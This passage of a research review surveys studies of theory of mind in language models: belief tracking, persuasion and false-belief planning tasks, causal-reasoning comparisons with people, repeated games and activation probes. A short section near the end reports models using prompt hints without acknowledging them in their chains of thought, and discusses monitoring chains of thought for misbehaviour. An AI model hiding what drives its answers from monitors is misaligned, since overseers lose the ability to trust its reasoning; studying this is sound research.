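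The $F_1$ scores are hard to interpret on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists for 21 other stories scored only 72.9% against lists that people wrote. GPT-5 decided whether two beliefs matched. When Llama 3.3 did this instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking hardly changed. A model also has to guess which beliefs are important enough to list, which is an auxiliary demand.

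Comparing models' lists of beliefs with their answers to ordinary questions about the same stories is more informative. Gemma 3 27B ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering questions. Bawatneh and colleagues also found that models sometimes answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was away. Either the model didn't base its answers on the beliefs it listed, or none of the questions depended on the mistaken entry.

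### Remembering what someone used to believe

A causal schema should also separate a person's past beliefs from their present ones, such as what Anna believed before and after she saw her keys. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models can do this in conversations designed so that a person's belief changes. In their example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, and then the manager says it needs 24 hours' notice.

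Their test has 5,794 multiple-choice questions. The six models averaged 63.9% when asked what a character believed after the change, and 67.5% when asked at what point the belief changed. But they averaged only 27.7% when asked what the character had believed before, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 70B did best on that question, with 40.9%. Llama 3.1 8B got only 12.1%, well below chance, so it must have favored wrong answers over the right one. In the restaurant example, the new belief is one of the wrong options.

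Nguyen and colleagues compare this with recency and interference in human memory, where new information makes older information harder to retrieve. A transformer can attend to any earlier word of the conversation, though, so it hasn't lost the old belief the way a person might forget one. It more likely fails to find the right passage or keep the two beliefs apart when it answers.

Nobody gave these questions to people, so we don't know whether people would show the same pattern. Language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions. The models tested were either small or from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, which could go back over the conversation in a chain of thought.

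### Changing what someone believes

Someone who understands how beliefs cause actions should be able to use that knowledge to influence people, an ability researchers call planning theory of mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests it with a game in which a persuader tries to get someone to choose one of three policy proposals.

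Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target currently prefers C. The target values both fast AI development and safety. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, the target will switch to A. But if the persuader reveals everything, the target will choose B. So the persuader has to work out what the target knows and wants, then reveal those two facts and hold back others.

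In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in one condition and had to ask about them in the other. A persuader that revealed facts at random would succeed at most about 7.5% of the time.

| Target | Persuader | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind revealed |
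|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better than people against the program when it could see the program's knowledge and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. When those were hidden, o3 asked fewer questions per game than people (4.7 vs. 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 vs. 2.5).

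Against human targets, o3 did at least as well as people in every condition, although its lead was significant only when it was shown the target's mental states. The researchers replayed against the program the hidden-condition conversations in which human targets had assigned values. Only 2% of o3's conversations would have persuaded it, the same figure as for human persuaders. Human targets often volunteered what they wanted, and they may have gone along with the persuader when they lost nothing by doing so. Successful persuasion is therefore weak evidence of planning theory of mind in both models and people. The results with human targets are also less certain because the researchers had to exclude over half of the games, leaving as few as 18 in one condition.

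Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal theory of mind, while o3 has an associative one that links visible signs of mental states to behaviour. They acknowledge other explanations, such as poor planning over several steps or trouble with a partner that never volunteers information. People also set a modest standard for comparison, since they failed in 78% of games against the program even when they could see everything they needed to know.

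*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model must give a character a particular belief through actions instead of conversation. The model's role is similar to Anne's in the Sally-Anne story. It can send characters in and out of rooms and move or alter objects. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model could let him see it there, send him out, and then move the machine. The hardest tasks combine several goals, some about what one character thinks another believes.

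GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. The comparison isn't exact, because the forty participants had all passed two practice tasks and used a click-and-drag display, while the models worked from text.

Slater and colleagues also wrote a question version of each task, in which a story produces the same beliefs and the model only has to report them. The table covers the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

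| Model | Passed question version | Passed planning version | Passed planning version after failing question version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

Models that were about equally good at reporting beliefs differed greatly in how well they could plan ways to produce them. GPT-5 passed the planning version of most tasks whose questions it had answered incorrectly, and did only slightly better, at 81.7%, on tasks whose questions it had answered correctly. If a model used one schema for both versions, it should tend to struggle with the same combinations of beliefs in each. However, the two versions used different sequences of events, which would weaken the relationship between their results even for a consistent reasoner.

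Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may rely on linguistic associations, because its success varied more than people's across five settings, such as a hotel and a military base. On false-belief tasks, the standard deviation of its pass rate across the settings was about four points, compared with about two for people. This is weak evidence, because with 88 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a spread of four points. The researchers also say their results don't show how similar GPT-5's process is to the human one.

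### Why the results conflict

GPT-5 succeeds about 80% of the time at planning how to give someone a false belief, yet it often fails to predict that Mary will pay for chips she doesn't know are mouldy. The tests' formats probably explain this difference, which can't be due to the model's age because both results come from GPT-5. Slater and colleagues' instructions state which beliefs the characters should end up with, so GPT-5 doesn't have to realise that beliefs matter. Gu and colleagues' question about what Mary will do never mentions her beliefs, and models do much better when a reminder mentions them.

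A similar difference may reconcile the two planning studies. In Slater and colleagues' study, characters go wherever the model sends them and their beliefs depend only on what they have witnessed, so the model never has to ask them anything. This resembles the condition in which o3 was shown its target's mental states, where it also beat people. Both studies are consistent with models that plan well from known mental states but are worse than people at finding out unknown ones. But GPT-5 is newer than o3, and without results for a newer model in Moore and colleagues' hidden condition, it is unclear how much of this weakness remains.

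Studies of reasoning models disagree about whether longer thinking helps. De Haan and colleagues concluded that it makes models more robust to changes in a story. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't consistently beat other models on theory-of-mind tasks, and that o3 and o4-mini did worse with more reasoning effort. On SimpleToM, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 predicted behaviour better than every non-reasoning model, but o1 and GPT-5 did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Setting o1 to reason harder raised its score only from 58.8% to 60.2%. A long chain of thought doesn't help if it leaves out what the character knows, as in the snake story.

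Researchers still disagree about what counts as theory of mind. Muchovej and colleagues require one schema that works in both directions and in different settings, while Slater and colleagues count any plan that produces the right beliefs. A model could meet Slater and colleagues' standard by combining several narrower methods, each suited to one kind of task. People may do this too, if they have separate fast and slow systems for tracking beliefs. Some inconsistency would then be human-like.

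## Do models draw causal inferences the way people do?

People's judgments aren't always consistent, so checking a model's answers for consistency can't show whether it reasons as people do. A more direct test is to give people and models the same problems and compare the whole pattern of answers, including the mistakes. Researchers have done this with short problems about cause and effect and with repeated games against an opponent.

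### Two causes of one effect

Suppose Anna walks to the study. She may believe her keys are there, or she may want a book from the shelf. Either reason could send her there by itself, and neither makes the other more likely. This structure is called a collider, because the arrows from two independent causes meet at one effect:

$$C_1 \rightarrow E \leftarrow C_2$$

Here $C_1$ is Anna's belief about the keys, $C_2$ is her wish for a book, and $E$ is the walk.

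Someone who sees the walk should think it more likely that Anna believes her keys are in the study. If they then learn that she wanted a book, the belief becomes less likely again, because wanting the book already explains the walk. This drop is called explaining away. If they learn instead that she didn't want a book, the belief becomes even more likely.

A collider also limits what people can infer about one cause from the other. Rehder (2025) explains in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* that causal networks obey the Markov condition, which means that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects carry further information about it. Neither cause in a collider has a cause of its own in the network, so the two are independent until someone learns whether the effect happened. Before Anna moves, learning that she wants a book shouldn't change anyone's estimate of where she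 thinks her keys are. An observer whose estimate does change has committed a Markov violation.

How much explaining away is right depends on how reliably each cause produces the effect, and on how often the effect happens without either. Researchers usually combine these with a formula called the noisy-OR:

$$P(E \mid C_1, C_2) = 1 - (1-m_1)^{C_1}\,(1-m_2)^{C_2}\,(1-b)$$

Each $C$ is 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the chances that each cause would produce the effect by itself. The leak, $b$, is the chance that the effect happens anyway, for some unmentioned reason. For instance, Anna might go to the study to close a window. The formula multiplies the chances that each possible cause fails to produce the effect, then subtracts the product from 1.

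To take some invented numbers, let both strengths be 0.8 and the leak 0.1, and suppose that each cause has a 30% chance of being present. Anna then goes to the study with probability 0.10 if she has neither reason, 0.82 if she has one, and 0.964 if she has both. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she believes her keys are there, given that she went:

$$P(C_1 \mid E, \text{no book}) = \frac{0.82 \times 0.3}{0.82 \times 0.3 + 0.10 \times 0.7} \approx 0.78$$

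$$P(C_1 \mid E, \text{book}) = \frac{0.964 \times 0.3}{0.964 \times 0.3 + 0.82 \times 0.7} \approx 0.34$$

An observer who knows nothing about the book would say 54%. The 0.44 difference between the two results measures how strongly the observer explains away.

A second observer thinks Anna is often in the study for no particular reason, so sets the leak at 0.4, with both strengths at 0.5. The same calculation gives 43% without the book and 34% with it, a difference of only 0.09. Both observers have followed the rules of probability exactly, so weak explaining away isn't necessarily a mistake. A Markov violation is harder to defend, because no choice of strengths or leak can produce one. The observer must have either assumed some hidden link between the causes or made an error.

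Colliders capture only part of reasoning about minds, because in the causal schema a belief and a desire usually act together. The studies below test whether a reasoner handles competing explanations as people do, using problems that aren't about minds. Inverse inference often requires handling such explanations.

### How people handle colliders

The human data come from a 2017 experiment by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann with 48 undergraduates at New York University. The students learned how three variables were related in economics, the weather or society. For example, some read that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students then answered 11 kinds of question, such as how likely it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, that a society with low mobility and low urbanization has low interest in religion.

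The students never learned how strong the causes were or how common each variable was, so no single number is correct. But a collider still constrains how the answers should relate to one another, and the students departed from those constraints. They explained away only weakly, and they rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect.

The same tendencies appear in other experiments. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), people's causal judgments usually move in the right direction but not far enough. People also treat independent causes as correlated even when the variables are abstract, so the bias doesn't depend on what they know about a topic.

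Rehder and Zachary Davis proposed an explanation called the mutation sampler, in which people imagine a few possible states of the system and judge probabilities from those. They start from a state that seems typical, such as everything present or everything absent, and reach others by making small changes. Thousands of samples would lead them to the ideal answer, but they take only a few and so rely too much on the typical states. The causes seem correlated because they are all present or all absent in those states.

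Rehder confirmed a surprising prediction of this account. He taught people a network of four variables in which every cause made its effect more likely, and they committed the usual violations. When he instead described one of the four relations as preventing its effect, the violations disappeared. The account predicts this because no state then fits all four relations, so people have no typical state to start from.

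Time pressure doesn't seem to drive these errors, though, as *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* also reports. This is a problem for the mutation sampler, under which less time should mean fewer samples and larger errors.

A simpler explanation for weak explaining away is that people may ignore changes in probability that are too small to matter. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, told 37 people about a fever spread by several kinds of mosquito. If a patient with the fever had been bitten by one kind, the chance of a bite from another fell by about four percentage points on average. Only about 35% of answers said so, roughly what guessing among "higher", "lower" and "same" would produce. If a test instead ruled out the first bite, the chance of the other rose by about 16 points, and about two-thirds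 of answers were right.

### The same questions for language models

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) asked four models the same questions the students had answered. They compared the models' answers with the students' using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings rank the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both scored about 0.63, GPT-3.5 scored 0.46, and Gemini Pro scored 0.37.

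When the effect had occurred, GPT-4o explained away more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the reverse, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present. These two models also shared the students' bias in violating independence and had it more severely, yet their ratings matched the students' least well overall.

The models also relied more than the students on prior knowledge of each topic. When the researchers fitted a causal network to each set of answers, the two causes had nearly equal strengths for the average student but clearly different strengths for the models. Rehder and Waldmann had chosen topics that undergraduates would know little about, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about economics and the weather.

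A year later, most models had moved away from the human biases. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models on the same 11 judgments. They varied the prompts in three ways, which gave eight conditions:

- The variables had either their original names or meaningless strings of ten characters.
- The prompt either contained only the problem or also included irrelevant text, such as a sentence about interest rates in a problem about something else.
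- The model either gave a number straight away or wrote out a chain of thought first.

Most models explained away much more strongly than the students, who scored about 0.1 on the measure used in Anna's case. Unlike the students, most models also correctly treated the two causes as independent.

Most models also made less allowance for unmentioned causes than the students did. To score each set of answers, the researchers fitted the noisy-OR to it and subtracted the leak from the average strength. A score of 1 means that the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else does. The first observer of Anna would score 0.7 and the second 0.1. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to 1.

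This last difference may come from how people and models interpret the task. The prompts contain no instruction about whether to consider causes they leave out. A student may think about real societies, in which mobility has many causes, while a model may consider only the causes in the prompt. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap. Researchers could test this by telling both groups explicitly that other causes exist, or that none do.

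Rank correlations with the students' ratings rose to about 0.85 and then stopped. The best models reached this level without a chain of thought, and many weaker models did so with one. The models may be converging on the answers of an ideal reasoner, which resemble the students' answers but lack their biases. Noise in the students' ratings could also hold the correlation down, so 0.85 isn't necessarily the highest a human-like model could reach.

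Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, though they remained less common than in people. A chain of thought largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, whereas the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less stable when it answered directly. The students saw neither the meaningless names nor the irrelevant text, so these results show how robust the models are but not how human-like.

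### Predicting a judgment the network has not seen

A flexible formula can fit almost any 11 judgments, so a good fit may mean little. As a stricter test, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) fits the noisy-OR network to ten of the judgments, predicts the eleventh, and repeats this for each judgment in turn. The score, $R^2$, is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average.

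The students scored 0.937 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored up to 0.99. The lowest score was 0.277 among models that answered directly, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 0.692 among those that used a chain of thought, for Claude 3 Haiku. So a single set of strengths, leak and starting probabilities describes most of these reasoners well, including the students.

The fitted values also help explain the differences in bias. Models that explained away strongly and respected independence had leaks between 0 and 0.1 and strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. Those that violated independence or explained away weakly had leaks between 0.15 and 0.62 and strengths between 0.25 and 0.82. The two observers of Anna fall into these two ranges. Dettki points out that a low leak isn't always better, because unmentioned causes matter in many real situations.

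Of the 30 models in this study, 27 explained away to some degree and 24 did so more than the students. Some of the 30 seem to be versions of GPT-5 with different settings. The students' explaining-away score is 0.09 in this study and about 0.1 in the 2026 paper. The difference is probably due to rounding and is too small to affect the comparison.

A high overall fit can hide errors on particular questions. The network can't violate independence, whatever its strengths and leak, so it must be wrong about the judgments in which the students did. It still scores 0.937 on the students' judgments because the 11 questions differ so much in other ways. For example, everyone rates the effect as more likely when both causes are present than when neither is. The 0.85 correlation between models and people can hide differences for the same reason. To tell whether a model reasons as people do, researchers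 have to look separately at the few judgments on which an ideal reasoner and a person disagree.

### Better inference, worse match

On those judgments, the more capable models are less like people because they correctly respect independence where people make mistakes. This would improve their score on a test with an answer key, but lower it on a test of how closely their reasoning matches people's.

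Everyday problems show a similar trade-off. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave such problems to 142 people and 46 models. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models often miss the right answer, "colder", though both do very well when the soup is on the stove.

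| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% |
| People | 71% |
| gemma-4-12b | 61% |

The small open model gemma-4-12b did worst of these four, but its answers matched the pattern of human successes and errors best of all the models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were much more accurate and matched people less well. When a second group of 70 people saw some questions again, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them, so the human errors weren't just lapses of attention.

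A model's reasoning is human-like only if it makes the same errors as people on the same questions. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro reasoned worse than the students about colliders, but they also resembled the students less than GPT-4o did.

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models both rely heavily on matching familiar patterns rather than on an abstract model of the situation. When they perturbed units inside the models, the match with people depended more on units that responded to a problem's content than on units that responded to its structure. This seems to conflict with the collider results, where the topic affected the students less than it affected the models. The choice of problems may explain the difference. People know a lot about soup and stoves, but the students knew little about what drives socio-economic mobility, so they had to rely mostly on the structure they had been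 taught.

Both results matter for tests of theory of mind because those tests mostly describe familiar situations. People may depend on the details of such stories more than they would if they applied a single abstract schema.

### Learning from an opponent

In a repeated game, a player has to use their view of the other person, not just report it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents in two such games. The agents were repeated runs of four models (DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), so they don't represent 2,099 different reasoners.

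The first was the inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects, and by shirking if not. People and models played the employee against a program that learned from their moves and accounted for how its own moves influenced theirs.

Sohail and colleagues wrote down three strategies as formulas. The simplest is learning from payoffs. The player keeps a value $V$ for each action and adjusts it after receiving a reward $R$, at a learning rate $\eta$:

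$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \eta\,(R - V)$$

A player who does this ignores the employer and repeats whatever has paid off. A player with first-order beliefs instead estimates the probability $P$ that the employer won't inspect. After each round, $a$ is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if the employer did:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \eta\,(a - P)$$

With second-order beliefs, the player also considers what the employer expects. Let $Q$ be the player's guess at how likely the employer thought the player was to work, and let $w$ be 1 if the player worked and 0 if not:

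$$P_{\text{new}} = P + \eta\,(a - P) + \kappa\,(w - Q)$$

The weight $\kappa$ is how much the player takes this influence into account. If it is zero, only first-order beliefs remain.

Suppose a player puts the chance of no inspection at 60%, and the employer doesn't inspect. With $\eta = 0.3$, a first-order player raises the estimate to 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72. Suppose the player also worked in that round and thinks the employer had put the chance of this at only 25%. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a second-order player adds another 0.1 × 0.75, reaching about 0.80, because the employer has seen the player work and will now expect more work and see less need to inspect. The higher estimate makes shirking more attractive.

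"First-order" reasoning requires less here than in a story about Sally. The first-order player predicts what the employer will do but doesn't have to attribute any belief to the employer. Only the second-order formula includes an estimate of what the opponent thinks.

### Which strategy fitted whom

The researchers asked which formula best predicted each group's choices, including one for a player who works with a fixed probability and never learns. Some models also played a second version, in which the prompt asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing. Finally, they simulated the formula that predicted best and checked whether it reproduced how often the group worked and switched, and how much it earned.

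| Players | Best-fitting strategy | Measures reproduced, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Second-order beliefs | 3 |
| GPT-5 | Second-order beliefs | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Payoffs | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | Second-order beliefs | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Payoffs | 0 |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict | First-order beliefs | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None beat the fixed probability | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked to predict | Second-order beliefs | 2 |

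GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 earned about as much as people, and every other group earned less. The last column shows why even the best-fitting strategy may describe a model's choices poorly. DeepSeek without the extra prompt worked in only 1.4% of rounds, but the payoff strategy fitted to its choices, which was the best fit of those available, worked in 66% of simulated rounds.

Asking a model to predict its opponent's move changes the task as well as the score. After making a prediction, the model is likely to look as if it tracks the opponent, even if it wouldn't have done so unprompted. The second-order strategy fitted Gemini's choices best, even though Gemini's predictions were right less often than a coin toss would be. A player can therefore be labelled second-order without understanding its opponent well.

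The other game was rock, paper, scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three. Its results improved as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. The comparison favoured the models somewhat, because they could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds per move and no written history.

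The strategy that fitted people best keeps revising an estimate of how many steps ahead the opponent reasons. It also fitted DeepSeek best without the extra prompt, but with the prompt, first-order beliefs fitted best. A related strategy, which considers several depths of reasoning but updates its confidence in them by a simpler rule, fitted GPT-5 best.

These labels, which group DeepSeek but not GPT-5 with people, seem misleading. The human strategy predicted GPT-5's choices about as well as the one chosen for GPT-5, and ranked lower only because it has more adjustable parameters. Under the human strategy, the estimated depth of reasoning reached the highest level for 80 of 184 people and 174 of 188 GPT-5 players, but for fewer than 2% of DeepSeek players. (Each model "player" combined three separate runs, one against each opponent.) DeepSeek also earned much less than people did.

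### What a fitted strategy leaves open

The result also depends on which strategies researchers consider. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that predict a player's next move, rather than starting from a fixed list of strategies. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them. The data came from 300-round games of rock, paper, scissors that 411 people and four models played against 15 kinds of bot.

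The program that described people counted how often the opponent had made each move. The ones for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even larger table. These three models won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner. Wang and colleagues refitted the human program's parameters to the models' games, but it still predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did. The models therefore differ from people in more than how fast they learn or how reliably they choose.

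None of these programs includes an opponent who forms beliefs about the player, but Sohail and colleagues found that people reasoned more deeply than that in the same game. The opponents and the candidate strategies differed, however. People may also reason more deeply when doing so improves their results, in which case there is no single human strategy.

More capable models depart from people in one-off games too. In a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33, someone who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites results in which people average about 37 and frontier models guess around 18. The paper's own tests used the older Qwen 2.5 models in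 a game where players contribute to a shared pot. People start by giving about half their money and then give less each round, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

Fits like these can rule out strategies. For example, if a group's choices depend on what the opponent is likely to expect, learning from payoffs alone can't explain them. Fits can also show that two groups need different descriptions, so they could form part of a fidelity score. But a formula with a term for the opponent's beliefs can predict a player's choices even if the player computes nothing that corresponds to that term.

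Wang and colleagues therefore call their programs hypotheses about how the players decide, and suggest looking for the same quantities inside the models. Sohail and colleagues couldn't do this because outsiders can't examine the activations of the commercial models they tested. With an open model, researchers could check whether the network keeps a running estimate of what its opponent expects, and whether changing that estimate changes its next move.

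## Can a model's belief tracking be read from its written reasoning or its activations?

Researchers can study how a language model tracks a character's beliefs by examining its chain of thought or its activations. The chain of thought is in plain English, but it may omit whatever actually produced the answer. The activations are a complete record, which researchers have to interpret. Researchers can now recover a character's belief fairly well from the activations of several open models, but the evidence that the models use this information is weaker.

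### Right answers without written reasoning

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, tested whether models have to write out who believes what. They trained five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, in two ways on the same 3,200 questions.

In reinforcement learning, the model wrote some reasoning and an answer, then received a reward of 2 points if the answer was right and −2 if it was wrong. It gained another point for following the required format and lost one for not following it. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the model saw only questions and their right answers, with no reasoning to copy.

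The training questions went no further than third-order beliefs. The table shows accuracy on fourth-order questions and on ToMi, an older test of first- and second-order beliefs that the researchers left out of training.

| Model size | Fourth-order: before | After rewards | After examples | ToMi: before | After rewards | After examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 29.4% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
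| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% | 54.1% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% | 47.8% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 54.7% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| 7 billion, long-context | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 54.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4o scored 46.2% and 62.0% on the same two tests, so after either kind of training, even the smallest model did better than GPT-4o on fourth-order questions.

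Reward training also shortened the smaller models' reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter, while its accuracy on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or parts of the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses stayed about the same length, and the long-context version usually stated what each character had done and who knew about it.

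GPT-4.1 rated the reasoning on fourth-order questions from 0 to 1, based on how logical it was and how well it fit the story. Reward training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's rating from 0.42 to 0.60 and the long-context model's from 0.52 to 0.72. A model with higher-rated reasoning can still answer fewer questions correctly. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rating, 0.83, but answered only 58.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.5% for the long-context model.

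Lu and colleagues also gave the written reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning from the larger, long-context model raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence. Reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 76.2%, or to 55.8% without the conclusion. The larger model's text evidently contains much of what a reader needs to find the answer, but this doesn't show that the larger model found the answer that way.

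After supervised fine-tuning, a model can do well on these tests without writing out anyone's beliefs. It may still track them in its activations, or it may have found a shortcut that doesn't require tracking them. As You and colleagues found, Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions rarely involve a separate event for each level of belief, so a rule that works for third-order questions may often work for fourth-order ones too. Fine-tuning on answers also cut the models' scores on a mathematics test nearly to zero, but reward training did not. The fine-tuned models may have learned something narrow, or just stopped working through problems in writing.

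### What a chain of thought can leave out

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who showed models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always right. The models then favoured the first option but generally gave other reasons for their choice. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints in their prompts, and models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

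In experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, human participants also confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. Comparing a model's explanations with a person's may therefore reveal little about how either reached an answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates two questions about a chain of thought. The first is what influenced the answer, such as whether a model said "basket" because the basket came first in the story. The second is what steps the model took, such as whether it considered what Sally saw. The experiments with hints address the first question. A chain could omit an influence and still describe most of the steps correctly, so researchers need separate tests for belief tracking. They could change "Sally did not see the move" to "Sally saw the move" partway through a chain and check whether the answer changes.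 If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that sentence.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. But chains of thought may be becoming less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's chains of thought contain less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in training methods or data, and even continued scaling, could make chains of thought harder to learn from.

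### Reading a belief from activations

The alternative is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with BigToM stories, including the one about Noor, whose coworker swaps the oat milk in her pitcher for almond milk. After each story they added a statement, in Noor's case about what the pitcher contains. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token in Mistral-7B, a small open model, and labelled each recording in two ways.

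| Does Noor see the swap? | The statement says the pitcher contains | True in fact? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

For each attention head, a probe takes the list of numbers $x$ that the head produced and estimates the probability that a label is "yes":

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

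The probe multiplies each number in $x$ by the matching weight in $w$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and uses the function $\sigma$ to turn the total into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels. The researchers then test the probe on stories that weren't used in training. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along $w$ raises the probability that the probe assigns to "yes".

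Probes for the true state of the pitcher worked on attention heads in most layers. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but they were over 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers.

The result for Noor's belief is more impressive because the last column of the table depends on both what she saw and which milk the statement names. A probe that only adds up weighted numbers couldn't work out that column from a separate number for each, so the network must already have combined them. However, a large network may form many such combinations that don't affect its answers.

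Zhu and colleagues treat the true state of the pitcher as the model's own belief. But a probe can get this label right just by detecting whether the statement names the original milk or the replacement. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that such a probe reaches 95% accuracy even on a model with 70 million parameters. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has its own belief to contrast with Noor's.

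Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on the residual streams of 12 models and found that larger models generally represent characters' beliefs more clearly. The best probes reached about 80% accuracy on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but about 60% on Pythia, a similar-sized model trained on about a seventh as much text. Training a model to follow instructions also raised probe accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points for the 7-billion version of Llama 2, but made little difference for the 70-billion version.

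### Checking the probe itself

A probe can have thousands of weights, so it may find a pattern even where the model represents nothing of interest. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In a control task, researchers train the same kind of probe on labels that have no real connection to the text. If the probe does well on those labels too, its success on the real ones may be due to its flexibility. A probe is called selective if it does well on the real labels but badly on the control.

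Bortoletto and colleagues applied this idea by randomly shuffling the labels for Noor's belief, and their probes' accuracy fell to chance. For the Pythia models, accuracy on the real labels was too low for the comparison to be useful. They also compressed the activations to far fewer numbers, so that the probes had fewer weights to adjust, and the probes usually kept most of their accuracy.

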